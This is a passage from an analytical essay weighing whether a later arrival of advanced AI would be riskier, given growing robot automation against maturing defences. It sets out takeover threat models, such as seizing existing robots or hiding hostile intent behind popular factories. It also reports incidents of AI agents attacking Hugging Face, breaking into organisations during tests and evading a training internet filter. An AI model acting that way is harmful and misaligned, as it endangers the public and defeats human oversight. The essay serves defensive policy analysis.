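The estimate is probably generous. The threefold gain from better management is based on the productivity gap between top and average firms, but top firms often have newer equipment as well as better plans. Davidson and Hadshar try to allow for this by assuming that AI would raise a firm's productivity by two standard deviations (a measure of how much firms differ), compared with three for individual workers. The gain for firms is still larger because productivity varies more among firms than among workers. Twice as many manual workers would also need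 twice as many tools and places to work, unless they shared them in shifts. Workers taking instructions through an earpiece can also still be tired, careless or suspicious.

Human labour is an imperfect substitute for robots mainly because people can refuse, as Carlsmith's remarks on secrecy suggest. But a hostile system might not need to ask anyone to do anything obviously wrong. Someone who bolts a motor into a frame may not know what the finished machine is for, especially when it looks like the other machines the company sells.

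Workers also increasingly take instructions from software. One reader of Lee's newsletter Understanding AI cites Amazon warehouses, where staff pick and pack goods as a computer directs. If a hostile system controlled that computer, it could send products anywhere without the staff noticing. This kind of automation makes people easier to direct without replacing them, and robot statistics don't count it. It could spread a long way during a delay, since it needs little more than phones and software.

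### Converting factories

A system that needed robots could start with existing factories. Kokotajlo points out that robots and cars use similar parts and materials, and that the world already makes millions of cars a year. A company with superintelligence and a lot of money could buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. It would make mining machines, construction machines, vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids, and use them to build more factories.

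*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives realistic times for converting and building factories. American carmakers have converted whole assembly plants in six to ten months. A new plant can take as little as six to nine months in China, where Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more.

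A shortage of parts could limit robot production before a shortage of factories does. Robot joints need reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A fairly simple humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went into humanoids. That is still about thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Hands with dozens of small motors would need many more reducers.

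Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume ordinary managers run the expansion and robots don't help build robots, so their estimates are probably too low for what a very capable AI system could organise. But they also assume almost unlimited money and willing governments, which a hostile system would have only if people didn't know it was hostile.

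### Simpler machines than robots

In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler argues against the usual picture of humanoid robots assembling more humanoid robots, because humanoids are too slow, clumsy and expensive for mass production. One robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Factories already do most of their work with much simpler machines that each repeat one movement very quickly.

In his example, making a product takes 1,000 movements. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, or it could pass the product along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one movement. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money (100 × 10).

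Engineers don't build specialized machines for every product because somebody has to design them, and each design may be useful for only one product. Drexler expects AI to take over this work. Generative models would design the machines, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers would make their parts. The models could also adjust the product to suit the machines, and the machines to suit the available tools. He thinks AI's ability to design matters more here than its ability to control robots. He mentions that countries could also design and produce new kinds of weapons much faster.

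If Drexler is right, humanoid shipments are a poor guide to how quickly a hostile system could start producing things. Stocks of machine tools, motors and electronics would be a better guide, and the world already has plenty of these. The main thing missing would be design work, which an advanced AI system would supply. This counts against the third premise.

But Drexler allows that such production may still need people. Someone has to assemble the unusual parts of each new production line, and he is content to leave this to human workers where necessary because it happens rarely. Chains of simple devices also work best in surroundings designed for them, so they could not fix a jammed conveyor in a Chilean mine. In his account, a hostile system could quickly make many copies of something but would still depend on people for much of the work that Lee has in mind.

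### How quickly could machines make more machines?

An industrial explosion, as Davidson and Hadshar use the term, would begin when AI had automated most thinking work and turned to physical work. They describe three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work and AI tells them how, which gives the one-time tenfold gain described above.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Machines replace the workers, and groups of factories make the parts for more machines and more factories. No single robot has to be able to copy itself.
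3. **Nanotechnology.** Extremely small machines build a very wide range of things. Small objects can be copied faster than large ones, which is why bacteria multiply faster than animals.

The speed of the second stage depends on how long it takes to double the number of robots and other machines. In the ordinary economy, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the first doublings in a fully automated economy would each take around a year.

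One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so if it made only new equipment, its capital would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under expert AI management might double their capital in one year.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as an average worker on $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The need for new factories stretches this to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour might cut it back to a year or less. The appendix is more cautious than the main text and ends by suggesting "a few years".

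Binder reaches a similar result with much more detailed data, the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An automated economy grows fastest when every industry produces just enough to supply the rest, replace worn-out equipment and expand all equipment at the same rate. In symbols, x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx, where x is the output of each industry, A is the materials used up per unit of output, K is the equipment needed per unit of output, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and g is the growth rate.

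Binder calculates that output could double roughly every year using 2017 production methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than investing it. The agreement between Binder's estimate and Forethought's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its first method.

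Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The figure that fits the economy as a whole is three. In that case, if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years.

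They base the upper limit on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison with grass and algae and estimates a doubling time of weeks, or possibly hours. These comparisons show that physics permits fast copying, but they are little help in estimating how fast industry could grow. Rats multiply quickly when they have food they didn't have to produce, whereas industry would also have to produce its own inputs.

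All these estimates assume that AI can control machines about as well as people control their own bodies, which Lee doubts. They also assume that enough people want the growth. *The Industrial Explosion* says in a footnote that none of the stages is inevitable, because people may decide to stop. Binder's yearly doubling assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If owners reinvested half, doubling would take twenty months.

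Binder also answers the worry about the last few tasks. If machines could do nineteen tasks in twenty, the people freed from those nineteen could all do the remaining one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. By then, he expects, AI would have worked out how to automate the rest. This is a reasonable answer about growth, but even an economy that was doubling every year would still depend on people, and could stop if those doing the remaining task stopped working.

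Binder's calculation of how the process would start bears most directly on the third premise. If AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, he estimates that total production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A more automated world would shorten this slow start. But *The Industrial Explosion* notes that early growth could come from redirecting ordinary factories to make robots, and those factories exist whether advanced AI arrives early or late.

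### When a head start matters

None of these authors calculates how much time a hostile system would save by starting with more machines, but the doubling times they give allow a rough estimate. A system that needs N machines, starts with N₀ and doubles them every T years will take T × log₂(N/N₀) years. If it arrives later and finds k times as many machines, it needs T × log₂(k) fewer years.

| Time to double the machines | Time saved by starting with 2.5 times as many | Time saved by starting with 10 times as many |
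|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 16 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |

The six-year row uses the recent growth of the world's robots, the one-year row uses estimates from Binder and Forethought, and the six-week row uses the breeding rate of rats. Growth of 2.5 times is the most that seems likely for factory robots over ten years. The calculation exaggerates the advantage because it counts only machines that help make other machines and assumes that the system controls all of them from the start.

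Even so, it shows how the value of existing automation depends on a system's ability. A weak system does not appear in the table because it could not get a mixed collection of seized machines to build anything, though it might still cause damage with them. A system that could double its machines every six weeks would be only a few months behind if it arrived in a world with a tenth as many robots. The head start would matter most to a system that could take over machines and run them competently but could improve or multiply them only slowly. Arriving in a more automated world might save that system decades of work that it could not otherwise finish.

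The width of this middle range depends largely on whether Cotra or Lee is right. If robots need decades of ordinary engineering even with help from very intelligent AI, many quite capable systems would fall within the range. If very intelligent AI can quickly solve the problems of robotic hands, repair and manufacturing, AI might pass through the range in a year or two. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might skip robots and use laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In that case, laboratories would matter far more than existing robots. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some way, but thinks such technology could take decades to develop.

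Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence even though it would then arrive in a vastly more automated world. In the group's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic output would still roughly double every year during the delay, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The recommendation is consistent with Kokotajlo's other views. If he thinks superintelligence could quickly build whatever robots it lacked, he has little reason to fear the ones already there, and much more to gain from ten more years of alignment research. The plan would be riskier if the first hostile system couldn't build robots that quickly.

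### Building takes time, and people can see it

An AI system that had to build its own machines would also have to do so in view of people, because the industry would be too large to hide. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 staff.

Lee made a similar argument in an earlier exchange with readers of Understanding AI. In most developed countries a large factory needs a permit, and local officials want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory is for. Workers would realise they were making military robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need a port and an airport before anyone could start building the factory, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce a lot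 of small arms, but Lee thinks winning a global war would also take heavy equipment that such workshops could not make.

His argument works well against a system that tries to build an army in secret, but less well against one that only has to hide its intentions. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the factories are public and popular because they make their owners rich and their countries strong. Binder thinks such a boom would be very hard to stop, because any state or country that refused the robots would see its neighbours profit from them. So even if people could see every factory, they might have no reason to close any of them.

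If advanced AI arrived later, a hostile build-up of robots would be harder to spot, because years of ordinary automation would have made another large robot factory less remarkable. A hostile system also might not have to build any robots if millions of capable ones were already at work. Even a system that could make its own within months might prefer to seize existing ones, because a sudden attack gives people no time to respond. Whether it could seize them would depend on how well their owners had protected them.

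## Which defences would also have matured?

If advanced AI arrives later, people will have had more years to build defences against it. They could fix flaws in software, build safer robots, learn how to test and control AI systems, and practise running essential services without computers. The argument that a later arrival is more dangerous holds only if this work would not cancel out what a hostile system gains from more automation. That depends partly on which defences improve over time anyway and which improve only if someone pays for them.

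### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Many break-ins rely on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an intruder do something its makers did not intend. AI models have become very good at finding these mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could search their own code before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month.

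Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install a correction, called a patch. Before they can, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who have to write and release the patch. According to Anthropic, security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, and is now limited by how quickly they can check, report and patch them.

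Anthropic also searches for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives its totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
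| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers released about 100 patches a month. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Many more suspected flaws were still waiting for review. By November, Claude models had found 37,966, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those they reviewed.

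These totals are approximate. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the patch count is probably too low. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. The November count also leaves out duplicates that earlier counts included, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, so reports may have grown faster than the table shows.

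The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the May results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic now publishes the details of an open-source flaw after giving the software's maintainers time to fix it, but this doesn't help outsiders check the 10,000 flaws that its partners found in their own software.

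Paid staff seem to make a large difference. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with a weaker model already on sale, largely because they were repairing their own code. But several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. AI can draft a patch, but someone who knows the program still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else.

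Even a released patch may take a long time to reach the machines that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to identify each other. The maintainers fixed it, but each device maker still has to add the corrected library to its own product and get the update to owners. A browser can update itself overnight, but a controller in a water works may have to wait until the works next shuts down for maintenance.

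Early access therefore helps some defenders much more than others. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. Anthropic expects other companies to have similar models soon, so the head start may last only months. That is long enough for a browser maker to fix its code and send out updates, but too short for a power company that replaces its equipment every fifteen years.

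### Writing code without the flaws

Developers can also prevent whole classes of mistake. Many serious vulnerabilities come from programs that read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and some programming languages make such errors almost impossible. Google began writing more of its new Android code in these languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, without Google having to rewrite the old code. Google found that five-year-old code had several times fewer flaws per line than new code, because people had already found and fixed many of them. This is close to a defence that improves with time alone, though it depends on Google continuing to employ people to fix flaws.

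For small, critical programs, a mathematical proof can give much stronger assurance. The developers specify exactly what the program should do, then prove that the code always does it. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof took around 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line.

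Engineers later used seL4 in an unmanned Boeing helicopter for DARPA, the American military's research agency. They ran the camera software and the flight controls in separate compartments. Professional hackers who were given control of the camera compartment could not break out of it. This is the kind of protection that would matter most for robots, since an intruder could take over a robot's least secure component and still be unable to move its arms.

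Most software has been too expensive to prove correct. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would change this by writing the proofs. The checking program would reject any invalid proof, so people could safely use proofs from an AI system they did not trust. They would still have to make sure that the specification described the right behaviour. For example, a valid proof that a robot obeys its authorised controller gives no protection if that controller is a hostile system.

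### Equipment that outlives its updates

Operational technology typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary information technology, according to *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST. The guide also explains why operators are slow to patch. A plant may have to run without interruption, so the operator has to plan any shutdown well in advance. An update not tested on that exact equipment could stop production or make a process unsafe. And the supplier of an old controller may have stopped producing updates or gone out of business.

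In 2022 Microsoft found serious unpatched vulnerabilities in 75% of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks. In 2023 it reported that a quarter of the industrial devices on those networks ran operating systems that their makers no longer supported. Microsoft sells security for this equipment, and its customers are not a random sample. But they are unlikely to be the most careless owners, because they had paid to have their networks checked.

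Even very rich companies fall behind on security patches. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry spread through the factories of TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips, and disrupted production for about three days. A supplier had delivered a new tool with the worm already on it, and the machines around it ran unpatched copies of Windows.

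Slow equipment replacement limits what a delay to advanced AI could achieve. If equipment lasts L years and owners replace it at an even rate, they replace a share t/L of it in t years. A ten-year delay would therefore be long enough to replace two-thirds of today's equipment if it lasts 15 years, but only 40% if it lasts 25 years, as controllers do at some plants. The new equipment would also have to be more secure than the old, and buyers often choose it because it connects to more things.

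Operators can protect equipment they cannot patch by controlling what reaches it. A data diode, for instance, is a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office, but nobody at head office, including an intruder on its network, can send commands back along the same cable. Hackers could not reverse the diode, however skilled they became. But the diode also rules out remote repairs, and it protects the station only if nobody adds a second connection for convenience.

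### Three layers of protection for robots

Most of the robots that a hostile AI might use do not exist yet, so their makers can still design them differently. In a RAND paper that compares hijacked robots to insiders, Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of protection. Makers would first design robots to be safe around people and to fail without causing harm, then secure them against tampering and hacking. Governments would support both with laws, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and a few bans.

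One of their proposals is that robots should accept software updates only while stationary and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would stop an intruder from installing software over the air while a robot was working. It would also ensure regular updates, since all the robots have to charge. But an intruder who had taken over the maker's update system could still send harmful software to the charging stations. Most robots charge at least once a day, so the whole fleet might be infected within a day or two. That is slower than a wireless update and might give the maker time to notice, but the stations would need an independent way to check what they were installing.

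Another proposal is a safe way to shut robots down remotely. A warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a drone that stops in mid-air will fall on whatever is below it. Vermeer and colleagues therefore suggest an order of priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place to wait for repair. Authorised controllers would have an encrypted channel for taking over a robot that had malfunctioned or been hijacked. Attackers would have a strong reason to target this channel, because controlling it would let them stop or redirect the whole fleet.

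Shutting down at a fixed limit also works less well as robots become more flexible. Alexander Robey points out in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that engineers could once predict most of the dangers a robot would meet. AI-enabled robots respond to many more kinds of input, so he recommends several layers of protection.

Least functionality may be the most useful idea for the argument about later arrival. Under this rule from computer security, a system should be able to do only what its job requires, which limits the damage if somebody takes it over. For example, a gardening robot could have a low top speed, and a robot that helps to lift elderly people could have a limited grip. A robot that only delivers parcels would not need hands. Makers could also leave out processors powerful enough to run an advanced AI model, so that a hijacked robot would become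 much less capable once its owner cut the connection.

Vermeer and colleagues would require the maker to justify each added ability to a regulator. They also raise the possibility of banning advanced AI from robot control systems. An advanced model could still help design a narrower controller that did one job and could steer around unexpected obstacles, but a person would have to authorise its installation. Robot makers are currently doing the opposite, building their control software on general models.

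These limits would be costly, since a robot that can do many jobs is worth more than a robot that can do one. The owner would bear this cost, while most of the safety benefit would go to other people. The paper accepts that almost every restriction would involve such a trade-off, and it does not recommend a general ban. It proposes allowing robot vacuums in most homes and offices, adding rules for places such as military bases, and banning them from the Oval Office. It also proposes making weaponised general-purpose robots illegal for civilians everywhere.

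Rules would also be hard to enforce. Companies could satisfy the wording of a ban while building what it was meant to prevent, malicious makers would ignore it, and inspectors could not easily check millions of machines. Physical protections can fail because people don't use them properly. In 2017 intruders reprogrammed the emergency safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch to prevent this, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes.

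### What European law will require

Makers of connected products have often had little reason to pay for security, because buyers cannot see it. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will bar them from selling hardware or software in the EU that they know contains an exploitable vulnerability. They will also have to sell products with secure default settings, limit the points where an intruder could get in, and provide free security updates, installed automatically where that makes sense.

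The Act also deals with equipment that stays in use after its updates stop. Makers have to support a product for as long as buyers can reasonably expect to use it, and for at least five years unless it will wear out sooner. A robot arm that lasts twelve years should therefore get much more than five years of updates, though that will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the rule.

One part has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, provide more information within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty covers old products too. It continues after the maker has stopped supporting them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes, so a maker might have to report a flaw without having to fix it.

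The larger gap is that the security requirements do not cover products on the market before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. If a factory robot lasts about twelve years, robots sold just before the deadline could be in use until the end of 2039. The Act also excludes cars and certified aircraft, which have their own security rules, and products made solely for defence, such as military drones.

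A second law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make a machine dangerous. In January 2026, manufacturers asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity rules until the Cyber Resilience Act applied, because the technical standards would not be ready until late 2026 (CECIMO, *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*). The EU amended the regulation later that year, but a Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

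The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar problem. Makers of some important products can certify their own work only if they follow approved standards, and Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that those standards were not yet available when the reporting duty began. In its *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, the European Commission expects some as late as 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full. Standards for humanoid robots are further behind. In Raconteur's *What happens when your robots go haywire*, a spokesperson for the British committee on robot standards says existing standards "are not keeping up" with these machines.

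Once these laws apply, security should improve a little every year without any new decision, as owners replace old products with ones that comply. Governments will still have to pay for inspectors, and manufacturers will have to pay for updates. Other countries would benefit only if manufacturers sold the same secure version everywhere, or if those countries passed similar laws.

### Why RAND wants to start before robots are common

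Vermeer and colleagues argue that governments should act now because robot designs, standards and control systems are still fairly easy to change. Many industrial systems are insecure because companies connected old equipment to networks its designers had not anticipated, then had to add security to millions of devices already in use. Highly mobile robots with advanced AI are still new enough to avoid this problem. Once millions of people own them, changes will be harder because makers will have built factories around particular designs and customers will expect certain features.

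By IDC's count, makers had shipped only about 50,000 humanoids by the middle of 2026, and it expects them to ship more than 750,000 a year by 2030. A security standard that took effect in 2027 would therefore apply to nearly all the humanoids in use by 2030. If it took effect in 2031 instead, perhaps a million or more older robots would fall outside it, unless their makers could upgrade them.

This means that a delay to advanced AI would not necessarily leave the world better prepared. After twenty years, there could be a large number of well-protected robots or just as many insecure ones, depending on what companies and governments decide in the first few years. Those early decisions matter because extra time does little to protect a robot whose hardware cannot support secure updates.

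### What people know about controlling AI

Unlike most other defences, a published method for preventing misalignment does not wear out, and any laboratory can use it without buying new machines. With ten more years, researchers would almost certainly know more. But they need salaries, computing power and access to capable models, and a method that works on today's models may fail on a much more capable system.

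Some research tests ways to discover a model's hidden aims. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective, then asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, failed. The experiment used one model with one planted objective, so it is weak evidence of how often such methods would catch a system that was trying hard to hide its aim. But the result suggests that outside testers need much more than a customer's access.

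OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to its technical report, it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. A company that takes this long to notice what its agents are doing could not rely on stopping a fast attack.

Both leading American developers then slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which the company restarted on 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments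 for several weeks.

These changes did not solve the problem. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, one of its agents got around a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The agent did little harm, and OpenAI caught it and reacted much faster than in July.

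Anthropic also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This could be an improvement if the evaluators get the kind of access that Marks's three successful teams had. But the promises are voluntary, and a company under pressure from competitors could restrict or withdraw that access.

Compulsory reporting is harder to abandon. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, though the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Investigators could therefore miss harmless escapes they would have learned from. Aviation regulators learn much from near misses,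 and Vermeer and colleagues use aviation as one model for a robot safety authority.

Governments also need a plan for a system that has escaped. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain such a system and agree beforehand with governments in several countries on how to work together. Nobody knows how well these measures would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because it is uncertain how effective different laws and policies would be.

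### Keeping things running by hand

When the other defences fail, people may still manage without the automated system. In December 2015 intruders took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. They then ran parts of the network manually for months because they could no longer trust the computers. The companies could do this because the substations still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

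The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro relied on older knowledge in March 2019, when criminals disabled computers across the company. It switched some production lines to manual control, working from printed orders, and had to stop others. In some plants, retired employees came back to show their colleagues how to do the work the old way. If the attack had come ten years later, fewer of those retirees would have been able to help.

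Recovery also requires spare parts and clean copies of software. In 2017 the NotPetya attack wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk and destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled who could use what on its network. One copy survived in Ghana, only because a power cut had disconnected the office there. Maersk used it to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. A company can avoid relying on a similar accident by deliberately keeping an offline copy.

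Physical equipment takes far longer to replace. A US presidential advisory council reported in 2024 that buyers waited 80 to 210 weeks for a large power transformer. If an attacker destroyed a few dozen at once, a region could be short of electricity for years unless utilities had already bought spares. Each spare costs millions of dollars and may sit unused for decades.

Manual fallback is the one defence that gets worse over time unless someone pays to maintain it. Operators lose their skills, and new plants often have no manual controls. Training is relatively cheap. If each of a plant's 40 operators spends two days a year practising manual operation, the total is 80 working days, or about a third of one full-time job. But if the plant needed 200 people to run it by hand, the 40 who remain could keep only part of it going, however well they trained. Keeping the other 160 on the payroll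 would cancel most of the savings from automation.

The owner can reduce that cost by deciding in advance what has to continue. A water company might keep enough people and manual valves to supply hospitals and basic household needs, and accept that everything else would stop. Governments can also pay for research. In 2019 Congress set up a programme to study whether simpler devices, including manual ones, could isolate the most critical parts of the American power grid from attackers, an idea partly inspired by the Ukrainian recovery.

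Organisations can also recover some lost skills if they act in time. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars after a gap of nearly ten years, because officers worried about attacks on satellite navigation. The Navy still had people and books to teach the subject, whereas a plant that had been fully automatic for thirty years might have no one who could teach manual operation and no books that explained it.

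## Which grows faster, the means of action or the defences?

If advanced AI arrived later, a hostile system would probably have more means of action, but people would also have more time to build defences. Nobody has measured both effects on the same scale, but a simple formula can show how large each would have to be for the later world to be more dangerous.

### One formula for both sides

Let q be the chance that a misaligned system tries to take over, or that people try to use AI to seize power or do serious harm. Let s be the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The risk is q × s.

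Automation raises the probability of success, s, and defences lower it. Both effects are easier to apply to the odds, s/(1 − s), because a probability of 60% cannot double. If advanced AI arrives later, automation multiplies the odds by a and better defences divide them by d, so the odds change by a factor of a/d. If automation triples the odds and better defences cut them to a third, the odds stay the same.

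Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that if advanced AI arrives early, q is 30% and s is 20%, so the risk is 6%. A delay gives researchers time to reduce q to 20%. What happens to s depends on a and d:

- If a = 2 and d = 3, the odds of success fall from 0.25 to 0.17. That makes s about 14% and the risk about 2.9%, less than half what it was.
- If a = 3 and d = 1.5, the odds rise to 0.5. That makes s about 33% and the risk about 6.7%, slightly worse than with early arrival.

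The two dates are equally dangerous when a/d is about 1.7. With q at 20%, s would have to reach 30% to bring the risk back to 6%, and the odds at 30% are about 1.7 times the odds at 20%. So the delay would still have been worthwhile even if automation helped a hostile system somewhat more than defences hindered it.

The table gives the risk after a delay for other invented values. The risk with early arrival is 6% throughout.

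| Chance of an attempt after the delay | a/d = 0.5 | a/d = 1 | a/d = 2 | a/d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 30% | 3.3% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 4% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2% | 3.3% | 5% |

If the delay cut q to 10%, later arrival would be safer even if a were four times d. If the delay did not reduce q, later arrival would be more dangerous whenever a exceeded d. Whether someone thinks later arrival is safer can therefore depend as much on their view of alignment research as on their view of robots.

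The break-even value of a/d also depends on the starting value of s. If q falls from 30% to 20% and s starts close to zero, the break-even value is about 1.5. If s starts at 80%, no value of a/d is high enough, because the early risk is 24% and the later risk could not exceed 20% even if every attempt succeeded. This fits the earlier finding that automation makes the most difference to systems in a middle range of ability.

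### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats q and s as separate, but a system or person that expects to succeed is more likely to try. Automation could therefore raise both, and good defences could lower both. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models this response in attacks on AI systems. The attacker decides how hard to search for flaws after seeing how much the defender has invested, so enough investment can deter the attack. Deterrence would make the ratio a/d more important than the formula suggests, whichever side it favours.

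Developers may also respond to safety research. A post called *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. If better techniques lead a reckless developer to launch sooner, q will fall by less than it would have if the launch date had stayed the same.

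The formula also leaves out failed takeovers, which could still kill many people and would probably kill more in a world with more robots to hijack. Better ways to run systems by hand might save many lives after an attempt, even if they did little to prevent one.

Finally, the formula compares two moments and leaves out the years between them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes those years by separating two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up for as long as people live with AI of a given ability. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however slowly developers make it. During a pause in development, state hazard keeps building up but no step hazard is added.

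Gan shows that a short pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if

m × A > w,

where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces all later hazards, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. If the research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

His numerical scenario covers 18 months of very rapid AI progress. He fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgements and does not present it as an estimate. At the start, m is about 0.086, A is about 1.39 (equivalent to a 75% chance of catastrophe) and w is about 0.002. The benefit of pausing for a month is then roughly fifty times the loss. By month 16 the loss exceeds the benefit, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

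Gan's model does not include robots, but they are easy to add. If automation raised all later hazards by a proportion g for each month of waiting, the condition would become (m − g) × A > w. If ten years of automation doubled those hazards, g would be about 0.006 a month, or a fifteenth of m in Gan's scenario. Automation would then hardly affect the case for a pause lasting months.

The comparison could be very different over a decade. Gan's value of m applies to researchers who already have extremely capable models to study and a large supply of computing power. If advanced AI were still far away, a month of research might achieve much less. Automation would outpace safety research if m fell below 0.006, meaning that research cut later hazards by less than about 7% a year.

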